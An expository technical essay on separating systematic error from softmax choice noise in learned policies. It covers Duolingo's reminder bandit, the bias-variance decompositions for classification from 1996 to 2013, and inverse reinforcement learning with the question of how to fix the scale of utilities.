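# Separating systematic error from choice noise in learned policies

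## The two components: systematic error and choice noise

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. A learned policy is one that a computer has fitted to data, such as a program that ranks job applicants, a trading system or a language model that answers questions. Such a policy can fall short of what its owners want through systematic error, where it reliably favours the wrong action, or through choice noise, where it ranks the actions correctly but chooses partly at random and so sometimes picks a worse one. Telling the two apart matters because the remedies differ. Correcting systematic error requires better data or a better statement of the goal, whereas reducing choice noise may require only a change of setting.

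### Policy, value and regret

Duolingo's blog describes how its language-learning app picks each learner's daily practice reminder. The app used to draw a message at random from a pre-written pool. The company's engineers replaced the draw with a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses from the same options and learns from the results which ones work. They started by analysing the results of about 200 million reminders from a 34-day period.

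The situation, in this case, is a particular learner on a particular day, with a language, a streak (the number of days of practice in a row) and a history of recent messages. The actions are the messages for which that learner is eligible. The intended objective is the measure of success that the people responsible for the system want it to maximise; take it here to be completed lessons, which is also what the algorithm counts as its payout. The value of an action is its expected score under the intended objective. The value of a policy is the average of the action values v(a), weighted by the probability π(a) that the policy gives to each action:

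V(π) = Σ π(a) · v(a)

Regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy under examination. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of programs that learn from rewards, defines regret the same way but, as is usual, measures value by the reward function the designers wrote down. Here we measure it by what they intended. Murphy points out that a program may maximise a badly specified reward and produce something its user did not want. The difference matters for an audit because a policy can have no regret under the written reward function and a good deal under the intended objective.

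Most learned policies give each action a score that estimates how good it is. The greedy version of a policy always takes the action with the highest score, which removes the randomness from its choices. Systematic error is the regret that remains. Duolingo's account shows where such errors come from. Many learners, especially those with long streaks, complete a lesson whatever message they get, so a message written for learners with long streaks would score too high. The engineers therefore had to compare each message only with others sent to the same type of learner. They also found that one template worked very well for people learning Chinese but was usually not the best choice for people learning English. A single score for both groups would have misranked the messages for one of them in the same way every day.

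Choice noise is variation in a policy's decisions when the situation is the same. Duolingo's system, for example, demotes messages that a learner has seen recently, because a message becomes less effective when repeated, so the learner gets different messages on different days. This variation is not choice noise, because the recent history is part of the situation and a rule with no randomness would produce the same alternation.

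A common form of choice noise comes from the softmax policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its score s(a) divided by a number T, the temperature:

π(a) = exp(s(a)/T) / Σ exp(s(b)/T)

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The algorithm that Yancey and Settles, in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, built for Duolingo has the word softmax in its name. As the temperature approaches zero the policy approaches its greedy version, and as it rises the choice approaches an even draw. (The inverse of the temperature goes by the name of precision.) Murphy gives some figures for two actions at temperature 1. With scores of 4 and 6, the better-scoring action gets 88% of the choices. With 4.9 and 5.1 it gets 55%. A cruder rule, which takes the top-scoring action except for a 10% chance of an even draw,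 gives it 95% in both cases. Softmax noise thus falls mainly on close calls, while the cruder rule makes large mistakes as often as small ones.

Regret then splits into two terms:

regret = (best value − value of the greedy version) + (value of the greedy version − value of the actual policy)

The left-hand bracket is the systematic error and the right-hand bracket is the noise cost. The identity is plain arithmetic, since the value of the greedy version enters once with each sign. Systematic error cannot be negative, because nothing beats the best policy. Noise cost can be. In this it differs from the variance of the statisticians' formulas, which measures spread around an average or a most common answer and never drops below zero. (Where decisions follow one another, the value of an action also depends on later choices, and the noise term has to take in later randomness as well.)

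Either component can occur without the other. Ilut and Valchev (2024), in *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences*, model a person who estimates the value of each action from past results and effortful deliberation. Without a motive to experiment, this person always takes the action with the highest estimate, so any regret is systematic error from imperfect estimates. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulate an animal with both faults. It forages at two boxes where food appears at rates of 0.15 and 0.10 per time step, but it plans as if the rates were 0.20 and 0.15. It also chooses by softmax, which the researchers describe as a further departure from optimal behaviour and adopted because their fitting method needs a policy with smooth derivatives. Setting the softmax temperature to zero would remove the choice noise, but the animal would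 still plan with the wrong rates.

### A worked example

Suppose that reminders A, B and C actually produce 10, 8 and 0 extra completed lessons per hundred learners. The system has learned scores that rank B above A, and it chooses by softmax at temperature 0.5.

| Reminder | True value | Learned score | Probability of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.0 | 0.259 |
| B | 8 | 1.5 | 0.705 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.035 |

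The policy is worth 0.259 × 10 + 0.705 × 8, or 8.238 with unrounded probabilities. The best policy always sends A and is worth 10, so regret is 1.762. The greedy version always sends B and is worth 8. Systematic error is therefore 2.0, and noise cost is 8 − 8.238 = −0.238. The noise cost is negative because the randomness helps, and switching it off would lose about a quarter of a lesson per hundred learners.

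The table shows why. Compared with always sending B, each choice of A gains 2 and each choice of C loses 8, so noise raises the policy's value as long as A is chosen more than four times as often as C. Under softmax, the ratio of those two probabilities is exp(1/T), which exceeds 4 when the temperature is below about 0.72. At temperature 1, noise lowers the policy's value by 0.313, to 7.687. The scores, and therefore the systematic error of 2.0, are the same at every temperature.

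*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) gives a short proof that noise does not help on average if each score equals the action's expected reward given the data so far. The greedy policy earns the largest of these expectations, while any randomised policy earns a weighted average of them, which cannot exceed the largest. The inequality still holds after averaging over situations and over the data sets that might have turned up. Noise can still help in a particular case, as it does above, because the data happened to be misleading. But the proof depends on the scores being correct expectations. If an auditor finds negative noise costs across many unrelated situations, the more likely explanation is that the scores are wrong and the randomness is compensating for their errors.

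The noise cost also depends on the other available actions. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) studies a softmax policy whose temperature falls as it learns. The paper bounds the policy's regret by terms familiar from the greedy policy plus a penalty for "leakage", the probability that falls on actions other than the one with the best record. The leakage penalty is much like the noise cost, although the result is an upper bound and not an exact split. When a problem has many nearly optimal actions, the leaked probability falls mostly on those, and regret grows at the same rate as for the greedy policy. A high temperature would therefore do little harm on a slate of forty good reminders, but it does more on the slate of three above, which includes the worthless C.

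### Why the order matters

The identity removes the noise first and leaves the wrong scores in place. We could instead correct the scores first and leave the temperature alone. Suppose the corrected scores are 1.5, 1.2 and 0, which are proportional to the true values and keep the top score unchanged. At temperature 0.5, the policy then sends A 63% of the time and is worth 9.002. Correcting the scores gains 0.764, and then removing the noise gains another 0.998. The total is still 1.762, but the noise, which seemed harmless under the first order, now accounts for more of the loss than the wrong scores do.

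| | At temperature 0.5 | Greedy version |
|---|---|---|
| Learned scores | 8.238 | 8 |
| Corrected scores | 9.002 | 10 |

Both calculations are correct, because the effect of noise depends on which option the scores favor. With the learned scores, noise moves some choices from B to the better A, but with the corrected scores it moves choices away from A, which always makes them worse.

Banks face the same problem when they must explain why this year's forecast of credit losses differs from last year's after the loan portfolio, the economic scenario and the models have all changed (Mei and Lin, 2026, *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*). Analysts usually swap in the new inputs one at a time and record the change at each step. The changes always add up to the whole difference, but when inputs interact, the amount assigned to each one depends on the order of swapping.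 *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) observes that theory does not single out one order as correct, and a common solution is to average over all of them. The result is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. With two components there are only two orders to average, which gives (2.0 + 0.764)/2 = 1.382 for systematic error and (−0.238 + 0.998)/2 = 0.380 for noise cost.

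The relevant figure for an operator who can change the temperature but cannot retrain the system is −0.238, the effect of that change. For someone who plans to retrain the scores and keep the temperature, it is 0.998, the loss that will remain after retraining. The average, 0.380, is even-handed but describes neither action. It is better suited to a summary that has to divide a shortfall between two causes when it is not known which of them will be fixed.

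Mei and Lin require every hybrid case in the averaging to be meaningful in its own right, a condition that is harder to meet here than one might expect. The greedy version with the learned scores is an ordinary policy that an operator could run. Engineers do train policies with randomness and deploy them without it, and *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses the effect of switching off the randomness when a policy must also respect constraints. The other hybrid, corrected scores at the old temperature, is less well defined. A softmax policy depends only on scores divided by temperature, so "the same temperature" means little until the scale of the new scores is fixed. If the correction had only swapped the scores of A and B, giving 1.5, 1.0 and 0, the noise cost after correction would have been 0.870. If it had used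 the true values, 10, 8 and 0, as scores, the policy would have sent A 98% of the time and the noise cost would have been 0.036. An analyst who reports the correct-first split, or the average, therefore has to say how the correction set the scale. Removing the noise first avoids this problem, which is a fair reason to prefer it as the default for a system already in use.

### Which randomness counts

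So far, the only randomness has come from drawing the action. The same policy, facing the same learner, may send A or B. Two other kinds of randomness are common in practice. The input may vary in ways that shouldn't matter, as when two people ask a language model the same question in different words. Training is also random, because it depends on the sample of data, the model's starting values and the order of the examples. A second run of the same procedure would have produced a somewhat different policy.

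An analyst has to declare which of these to average over, because the same behaviour can move from one component to the other. Suppose a company trains its reminder system ten times and gets ten greedy policies, seven that always send A and three that always send B. If the company has deployed one of the three that send B, an auditor of that system will find a systematic error of 2.0 and no noise. A researcher who studies the training procedure will pool all ten and find that it usually produces A but produces B 30% of the time, which gives a systematic error of zero and a noise cost of 0.6. Both are right, the auditor about the deployed policy and the researcher about the training procedure. A learner who uses the deployed system still gets B every morning, even though another training run might have sent A.

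In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study of errors by language models, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) hold one trained model fixed and vary the input and the sampling of the output. They note that the classical literature on bias and variance instead retrains a model many times and averages over the training runs. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, each of their samples had both a fresh random seed and a different set of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance they report there combines sensitivity to the prompt with randomness in sampling. Setting the temperature to zero would remove only the randomness in sampling. They also point out that bias has no meaning without a target. The same is true of systematic error, so until someone has stated the intended objective, one can measure how much a policy varies but not whether it is systematically wrong.

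Whether two phrasings describe the same situation is a judgement about what should matter to the decision, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree. For example, a loan applicant who writes "I lost my job" may or may not be telling the lender the same thing as one who writes "I am between jobs". A change in the answer is correct if the difference in wording carries relevant information. Otherwise it is choice noise, even if the system always gives the same answer to identical text.

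### Randomness that someone wants

The identity counts noise as a loss by default, which is reasonable for a single decision-maker. Murphy cites a standard result that every finite decision problem of the usual kind, in which the program observes the state of its environment, has at least one optimal policy without randomness. The result assumes that the decision-maker already knows the values, that the objective counts only outcomes, and that the environment does not adjust to the policy. When one of these assumptions fails, the benefits of randomness may justify the loss.

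The most common exception is noise that helps the program learn. In the worked example, the greedy version sends B forever, collects no further evidence about A, and so never discovers its mistake. The softmax policy sends A about a quarter of the time and will eventually have enough data to correct the ranking. This is exploration, in which noise lowers the policy's value today but reduces systematic error later. Thompson sampling, a well-known method, ties the amount of randomness to what the program still does not know by picking each action with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. In Ilut and Valchev's model of a person, the temperature similarly rises with uncertainty about the values and falls to zero when nothing remains to learn. Cooling too early can also do harm. Overman and Bayati recall an earlier result that, with few actions, a softmax policy on any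 fixed cooling schedule can end up with regret that keeps growing in proportion to time, typically because early accidents in the data leave it with a permanent preference for the wrong action. Measuring the policy's value on a single day captures the loss from exploration but not the later benefit.

People use lotteries to be fair rather than to learn. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) starts from the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. If two patients have equal claims on one kidney, choosing between them by rule overrides the loser's claim, whereas a lottery gives each claim some weight. Broome extends the argument to nearly equal claims, because it would be odd if a slightly weaker claim earned no chance at all. This leads to a weighted lottery, in which a stronger claim brings a better chance and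 every real claim brings some chance. Schools, medical schools and hospitals with scarce COVID-19 treatments have all used lotteries of some kind.

Suppose two candidates with claims of strength 0.9 and 0.8 compete for one place in a lottery, with chances proportional to the strength of their claims. The expected strength of the winning claim is 0.853, which is 0.047 lower than under a rule that always picks the stronger claim. Whether that reduction is too much depends on the intended objective. If the people responsible care only about the strength of the claim they satisfy, it is a loss. If they also want every claimant to have a chance, the lottery may be the best policy they have, and the apparent loss comes from leaving fairness out of the score. Jain and colleagues give a reason for randomness that does not depend on Broome. Scores are uncertain, and when many employers buy the same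 hiring software, a fixed cut-off can reject the same wrongly scored person everywhere. Some randomness spreads such mistakes across applicants.

Even with a given score, a little randomness can widen the choices open to an institution. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) replaces the fixed cut-off in yes-or-no decisions with a smooth curve, so that people near the threshold have an intermediate probability of a yes. A fixed cut-off is the limiting case of an infinitely steep curve, so the best available trade-offs between the decision-maker's interests and those of the people it decides about can be no worse than before, and for some data distributions they are strictly better. One can object that a lottery makes a decision harder to explain to the person who loses it, and that a better score would be preferable, but a better score is not always available.

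The last exception occurs in games, and it is the one most likely to mislead an auditor who works from records. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who mixes the three moves evenly at random breaks even on average against anybody, while a player who always throws rock loses every round once the opponent notices. Game theorists call the random choice a mixed strategy, and traders who do not want others to anticipate their orders have a similar reason to vary what they do. An auditor who replays past games can wrongly conclude that the randomness should be removed, because the replay holds the opponents' moves fixed. If the opponents happened to throw scissors slightly more often than paper last month, always throwing rock would have won slightly more than the even mix on that record, and the randomness would show a positive noise cost. But if the player had actually thrown rock every time, the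 opponents would soon have changed their moves.

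## Bias and variance formulas for choices, 1996 to 2013

To measure how much choice noise worsens a policy's results, an auditor has to run the policy's greedy version or at least see the scores behind its choices, but many systems output only their decisions. An older statistical method divides error into bias and variance using only several answers to the same case and the correct answer. Statisticians developed it for numerical predictions, and in the 1990s several researchers tried to extend it to choices among categories. Their formulas differ so much that one can attribute nearly all of a system's errors to bias while another attributes most of them to variance.

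### Squared error, and why categories are harder

Suppose a system estimates the cost of a repair whose true cost is 100. Half of its estimates are 108 and half are 116. The average estimate is 112, so the bias is 12 and the bias squared is 144. Each estimate lies 4 away from the average, so the variance is 16. The average squared error is (8² + 16²)/2 = 160, which is the sum of the two. If the true cost also varies, and is 95 or 105 with equal probability, the error rises by another 25. That is the variance of the cost itself, and no estimator can remove it. In general:

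squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) introduced the formula to machine learning. It holds because deviations from an average themselves average to zero, leaving no term that mixes bias with variance.

Variance can mean how widely the estimates spread or how much error that spread adds. *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions* (James, 2003) shows that these two quantities are equal under squared error but can differ under other loss functions. James called the added error the variance effect. Its counterpart, the systematic effect, is the added error of a system that always gives its typical answer.

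When a system's outputs are categories, its error generally can't be written as a bias plus a variance that depends only on the system. "Approve" and "refuse" have no average, and error is usually measured by 0/1 loss, which counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose a system approves a certain application in 70% of runs and refuses it in 30%. We can take "approve" as its typical answer and define the bias as the 0/1 loss of that answer. If approval is correct, the error rate is 0.3 and the bias is 0, so the variance must be 0.3. If refusal is correct, the error rate is 0.7 and the bias is 1, so the variance must be −0.3. The variance therefore depends on which answer is correct, even though the system is the same in both cases. Taking "refuse" as the typical answer leads to the same problem.

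Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proved that this failure is general. Only one family of error measures, described below, allows a clean split, and 0/1 loss does not belong to it. Any formula for splitting classification error therefore lacks some property of a clean split, and the formulas of the 1990s differ mainly in which property they lack.

### Average probabilities

Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, kept squared error but applied it to probabilities. Let P be the probability that the system approves and Q the probability that approval is correct. For two categories, their terms are:

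bias² = (Q − P)²

variance = P(1 − P)

noise = Q(1 − Q)

The three terms add up to the error rate, and none of them can be negative. An earlier formula by Kong and Dietterich (1995) defined variance as the error left after subtracting the bias, so variance could be negative.

James objected that the formula rewards a system for matching probabilities, which is not what a good decision-maker does. If 80% of a group of identical-looking applications deserve approval, the best policy is to approve them all, which gives an error rate of 0.2. Kohavi and Wolpert's formula divides that error into 0.16 of noise and 0.04 of bias squared, so the best possible policy counts as biased. The objection is sound where the correct answer is uncertain, but it doesn't apply where every case has one known correct answer, because Q is then 0 or 1 and the best policy has no bias.

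### The most common answer

Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, started from the typical answer instead. He defined the "main prediction" as the answer with the smallest average loss when compared with all the system's answers. Under squared error this is the mean, and under 0/1 loss it is the most common answer. Bias is the loss of the main prediction relative to the best answer, and variance is the average loss of the individual answers relative to the main prediction. With two categories and no noise:

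error rate = B + (1 − 2B)V

where the bias B is 0 if the most common answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, and V is the share of answers that depart from it. If a system gets a case right in 30% of runs, then B is 1, V is 0.3 and the error rate is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Variance lowers the error here, because every departure from the usual wrong answer lands on the right one. Domingos thought this helped to explain why unstable methods such as decision trees, which can change a good deal when their training data change a little, often classify well.

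Variance helps less when there are more than two categories, because a departure from one wrong answer may lead to another. James gives an example with three categories, which are correct with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Two classifiers each choose the middle category half the time, so both have a variance of 0.5. The rest of the time, one mostly chooses the best category and the other mostly chooses the worst. Their error rates are 0.59 and 0.71, compared with 0.60 for a system that always chooses the middle category. Reminders A and C in the earlier worked example moved the policy's value in opposite directions for the same reason.

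The size of the effect changes when some errors are worse than others. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed illness has a loss of 10, and the system usually misses the illness, each departure from its usual answer reduces the loss by 10.

In a longer version of the paper, *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Domingos argued that it is better to define bias and variance the same way for every loss, and then see how they combine, than to choose definitions that force them to add up. James used the same definitions but objected that the multiplier on the variance depends on the bias. He preferred to report the effects of bias and variance separately, since those effects do add up. His variance effect equals the noise cost from the previous section if a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and if the system's most common answer is also the one it scores highest. That last condition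 always holds for a softmax policy.

The choice of definition matters a great deal in practice. James trained decision trees on 100 simulated training sets with 26 categories and found an average error rate of 33.5%. He then split that rate using several definitions, including Breiman's (1996), which assigns all the avoidable error on a case to bias or to variance, depending on whether the most common answer is the best one.

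| Definition | Bias or systematic effect (%) | Variance or variance effect (%) | Noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and Dietterich | 32.2 | 1.3 | not separated |
| Kohavi and Wolpert | 1.8 | 16.8 | 14.9 |
| Breiman | 1.6 | 8.8 | 23.1 |
| James | 2.2 | 8.2 | 23.1 |

Kong and Dietterich's formula attributes almost everything to bias, partly because it has no noise term. Kohavi and Wolpert assumed zero noise when they worked with real data, as did Domingos, because noise is hard to estimate. James warned that this assumption can greatly exaggerate bias. An auditor can make the same mistake by treating one clerk's past decision as the correct answer when another clerk would have decided differently.

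### Predicted probabilities

Some systems report a probability for each answer. A common way to score them is cross-entropy, or log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Heskes (1998), in *Bias-variance decompositions for likelihood-based estimators*, showed that this loss does have a clean split, provided that one averages the predictions in the right way. The right average is the normalised geometric mean:

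p̄(c) = exp(E[log p(c)]) / Z

where p(c) is the probability that a run gives to category c, E is the average over runs, and Z is the sum of the numerators over all categories, so that the averaged probabilities add up to 1. With two categories, this amounts to averaging the log-odds.

Suppose one run gives "approve" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. The odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, and their geometric mean is 3 to 1, so the averaged probability is 0.75. If approval is correct, the average log loss is 0.399. The loss of the averaged prediction is 0.288, which is the bias, and the remaining 0.112 is the variance (the figures are rounded). If refusal is correct, the average log loss is 1.498 and the bias is 1.386, but the variance is still 0.112 because it depends only on how much the two runs differ.

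The ordinary average, 0.70, lacks this property because it leaves a remainder of 0.043 if approval is correct and 0.294 if refusal is correct. Heskes criticized the version that Wolpert (1997) proposed in *On Bias Plus Variance* for the same reason, since its variance term depends directly on the correct answer.

The geometric mean also has a weakness, because it is zero for any answer to which a single run gives zero probability, whatever the other runs predicted. Systems that report only a decision in effect give zero probability to every other option, so a wrong decision has infinite log loss. Analysts usually replace the zeros with a tiny number; Hägele and colleagues used 10⁻¹² for language models. Each wrong decision then has a log loss of about 27.6, and any run that gave the correct answer zero probability can still outweigh the more moderate predictions of other runs.

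Heskes worked out what happens to the split as the tiny number shrinks towards zero. After rescaling, the variance becomes the share of answers that differ from the most common one, and the bias becomes the remaining error. For a system that is right in 30% of runs, this gives a variance of 0.3 and a bias of 0.4. Both are positive, unlike the terms in Domingos's formula, but as Heskes noted, the bias is no longer the error of any average system. A system that always gave the most common answer would be wrong every time, so its error would be 1 rather than 0.4.

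Squared error and cross-entropy both belong to the family of Bregman divergences. To construct one, take a smooth convex function F and measure how far its graph at x lies above the tangent drawn at y:

D(x, y) = F(x) − F(y) − F′(y)(x − y)

When F(x) = x², the Bregman divergence is (x − y)². When F is the sum of x log x over the categories, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, which equals log loss when the correct answer is certain. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025) gives a short proof that every Bregman divergence splits exactly into noise, bias and variance. The note had been on Pfau's website since 2013 and became widely cited, although Pfau points out that Buja, Stuetzle and Shen had reached essentially the same result in 2005, in work on scoring rules for probability estimates.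 Heskes (2025) proved the converse, that apart from changes of variable, no other measures split cleanly.

### Pass or fail

Many audits record only whether each decision was right. Write Y = 1 for a right decision and Y = 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the probability of a right decision on a given case. The target is always 1. Since Y is either 0 or 1, the squared error (1 − Y)² is the same as 1 − Y, and its average is the error rate, 1 − p. The average of Y is p, so the bias squared is (1 − p)². The variance of Y is p(1 − p). Hence:

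1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is Kohavi and Wolpert's formula when the target is certain. Hägele and colleagues use it for unit tests of code written by language models.

Suppose we run the system twice, independently, on the same case. The bias squared is the probability that both runs are wrong. The variance is the probability that the first run is wrong and the second is right. Dividing the variance by the error rate gives the error-incoherence, which is p for a single case. Over a set of cases, it is the probability that a second run would correct a randomly chosen error.

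Error-incoherence therefore partly measures accuracy. A system that passes a test 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 90% on that test, and one that passes 10% of the time has 10%. If a new version of a system passes more often on cases it used to fail, its remaining errors on those cases will look less systematic, even if nobody has done anything to make it more consistent.

Recording only pass or fail also hides variation among wrong answers. Suppose the correct category is A, and the system picks B half the time and C the other half. It never passes, so the pass/fail variance is zero and all the error is bias. Kohavi and Wolpert's formula for several categories, which adds up the squared differences in probability and halves the total, gives a bias squared of 0.75 and a variance of 0.25. An auditor should use the pass/fail version to learn whether a rerun might succeed, and the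 three-category version to check whether the system treats identical cases differently.

Kohavi and Wolpert also showed that estimates based on plain frequencies are biased, and they gave a correction. In the pass/fail case, the variance estimated from n runs is on average (n − 1)/n times the true variance, and the shortfall is added to the estimate of squared bias. For a case with p = 0.7, the true variance is 0.21, but the estimate from five runs averages 0.168. Multiplying the variance estimate by n/(n − 1) corrects this.

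### Two hundred case files

Suppose a system decides 200 case files. It gets 20 wrong every time, gets each of another 40 wrong in 30% of runs, and always decides the rest correctly. An auditor runs the system many times on each file and works out what would happen if the office adopted the majority decision.

| Files | Number | Errors per run | Bias² | Variance | Errors after majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
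| Always wrong | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong in 30% of runs | 40 | 12 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Always right | 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 32 | 23.6 | 8.4 | 20 |

Variance accounts for 8.4 of the 32 expected errors (26%), but a majority vote over many runs removes 12 (37.5%). The difference of 3.6 errors is the squared bias on the 40 unstable files. Kohavi and Wolpert compute bias from the gap between the system's average score on these files, 0.7, and a perfect score of 1. Domingos computes it from the most common decision, which is correct on these files, so the bias is zero.

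Both percentages are correct. If the office reruns the system on a file it got wrong, the new decision has a 26% chance of being right. If the office instead takes many decisions on every file and goes with the majority, it would avoid 37.5% of the errors. Fewer runs achieve only part of that reduction, with the expected number of errors falling from 32 to about 28.6 with three runs per file, 26.5 with five and 22 with fifteen.

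The two figures can also point in opposite directions. Suppose the system gets the 40 unstable files wrong in 70% of runs instead of 30%, so that it makes 48 errors per run. The variance is still 8.4, because p(1 − p) is the same for 0.3 and 0.7, but it is now 17.5% of the error. A majority vote gets all 40 files wrong and raises the number of errors to 60. The office could not have predicted this from the variance alone, which is the same whether voting removes 12 errors or adds 12.

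If the system usually gets half of the unstable files right and the other half wrong, voting does not change the total of 40 errors per run, because it makes the decision always right on 20 files and always wrong on the other 20. Domingos's bias and variance, averaged separately, come to 40 and 12 files, which do not add up to 40 errors. The total is correct only if one adds the variance on files the system usually gets right and subtracts it on the others. For this reason, Hägele and colleagues do not compute error-incoherence from 0/1 loss.

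The mode-based split is therefore more useful for deciding whether to adopt voting. The auditor should report it for each file, or at least separately for files the system usually gets right and files it usually gets wrong. The mean-based split is better for tracking a system over time because its terms add up across files and change smoothly with p, whereas the mode-based bias jumps from 0 to 1 when p falls below one half.

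### From retrained models to repeated runs

Researchers in the 1990s wanted to know how much a learning method's answers depend on the data it happens to receive, rather than how much one system's answers vary across repeated runs. Domingos's experiments show the usual procedure. He took 30 data sets and kept a third of each for testing. From the rest of each, he drew 100 training sets at random with replacement and trained a model on each one. He measured variance as the disagreement among the 100 models' answers to every test case.

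The algebra also works for other kinds of repetition. Domingos had already noted that his definitions apply to any scheme for choosing training sets, and Heskes remarks in his 2025 paper that only the distribution of predictions matters, not its source. Hägele and colleagues keep one trained model and average over its runs. The formulas stay the same, but part of the error moves between bias and variance.

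Suppose half of all training runs produce a model that decides a certain file correctly 90% of the time, and the other half produce one that does so 50% of the time. Across the whole training procedure, p is 0.7, so the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21. An auditor of the better model finds a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, while an auditor of the worse one finds 0.25 for both. The averages over the two models are 0.13 for squared bias and 0.17 for variance. The total error is still 0.30, but 0.04 of it now counts as squared bias instead of variance, much as with the ten reminder systems in the previous section.

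The classical advice for reducing each component therefore does not apply here. James recommends a more flexible classifier if bias is the main problem and a less flexible one if variance is. That makes sense when variance comes from retraining, since flexible methods tend to fit chance patterns in their training data. But variation between runs of a single model does not indicate that the model is too flexible, and an operator may be able to reduce the variation by lowering the temperature.

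The effect of voting also depends on whether the votes come from separately trained models or from repeated runs of one model. Breiman's bagging method trains many models on resampled data and takes the majority answer. In James's simulation with 26 categories, bagging cut the variance effect of decision trees from 8.2% to 5.1% and the systematic effect from 2.2% to 1.5%. A single trained tree always gives the same answer to the same case, so a majority vote over a hundred runs of that tree would have reduced neither effect.

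## Inferring an objective from noisy choices, 2000 to 2026

The bias and variance formulas need a correct answer for every case, but often an analyst has only a list of situations and what a person or program chose in each. The analyst can then look for the objective that best explains the choices and estimate how noisily the decision-maker pursued it. Behaviour alone is not always enough to separate systematic error from choice noise in this way, because a mistake that the decision-maker makes every time looks just like a preference, and the size of the noise has no meaning until someone fixes the unit of value.

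*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields that work on this problem. Economists build on the random utility models that Daniel McFadden published in 1973, and they use fitted preferences to predict how people will respond to untried policies. One group estimated Danish car owners' preferences from data collected under a very high tax on new cars, then calculated what would happen under a lower one. Computer scientists call the task inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward function from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended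 routes by 16–24%.

### From utilities to choice probabilities

In a random utility model, each action a has a value u(a) that the analyst can estimate, plus a shock that the decision-maker sees and the analyst does not. The decision-maker takes the action with the highest total. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail, the choices follow the softmax formula given earlier, with u(a) as the score and the precision β in place of 1/T. To fit the model, the analyst multiplies together the probabilities of all the choices in the record:

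L(u, β) = Π exp(β u(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σ exp(β u(sₜ, b))

Here sₜ and aₜ are the situation and the choice at time t, and each sum is over the actions b available at that time. This product is the likelihood, and the best-fitting utilities and precision are those that maximize it.

Ng and Russell's method had no noise term. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes it as looking for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed the maximum entropy version, which has mostly replaced it. Their version gives each sequence of actions a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so a slightly worse sequence is only somewhat less likely. Rawat and Rust show that this leads to the same softmax formula as the economists'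 model, although the two fields explain the randomness differently.

Suppose a commuter has three routes to work and over 1,000 days takes B 665 times, A 245 times and C 90 times. The logarithm of the ratio of two frequencies gives the difference in utility multiplied by the precision. It is about 1 between B and A and about 1 between A and C, so utilities of 2 for B, 1 for A and 0 for C fit the record at a precision of 1. (Utilities of 12, 11 and 10 would fit equally well, since only differences matter.)

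We cannot tell from the fit how much value the commuter loses to randomness. In the economists' version, the commuter always chooses well and takes A when, for example, an accident has blocked B. The average value of the choices, including the shocks, is log(e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 2.41, compared with 2 for always taking B. If the departures from B are slips, the average value is only 1.58. Advising the commuter to take B every day would lower the average value by 0.41 in the first case and raise it by 0.42 in the second, even though the record of choices is the same in both. In the terms used here, the first commuter has no choice noise, because the accident is a part of the situation that the analyst failed to record.

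The maximum entropy version offers another explanation, that the decision-maker values randomising. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about randomness for its own sake. They point to a model by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay in which information about the options is costly, so people settle for an imperfect idea of which is best. That model also produces softmax choices.

### Fixing the scale

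Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 at a precision of 1 fit the commuter's record, but so do utilities of 4, 2 and 0 at a precision of 0.5. Only the product of precision and utility enters the formula, so doubling one and halving the other changes no probability, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish the two sets. Both sets rank the routes the same way and put A halfway between B and C. But if the departures from B are slips, the average utility lost to them is 0.42 with the first set and 0.85 with the second.

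The simplest solution is to fix the temperature by convention. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn a reward function in one environment and use it in another. It sets the temperature in the first environment to 1 and measures rewards in units of that temperature, so the temperature in the second environment is relative to the first. This loses nothing when the goal is to transfer rewards, but it would be a poor choice for comparing the noise of two people, because a commuter who cares twice as much about the route and one who chooses twice as carefully would get the same fitted utilities.

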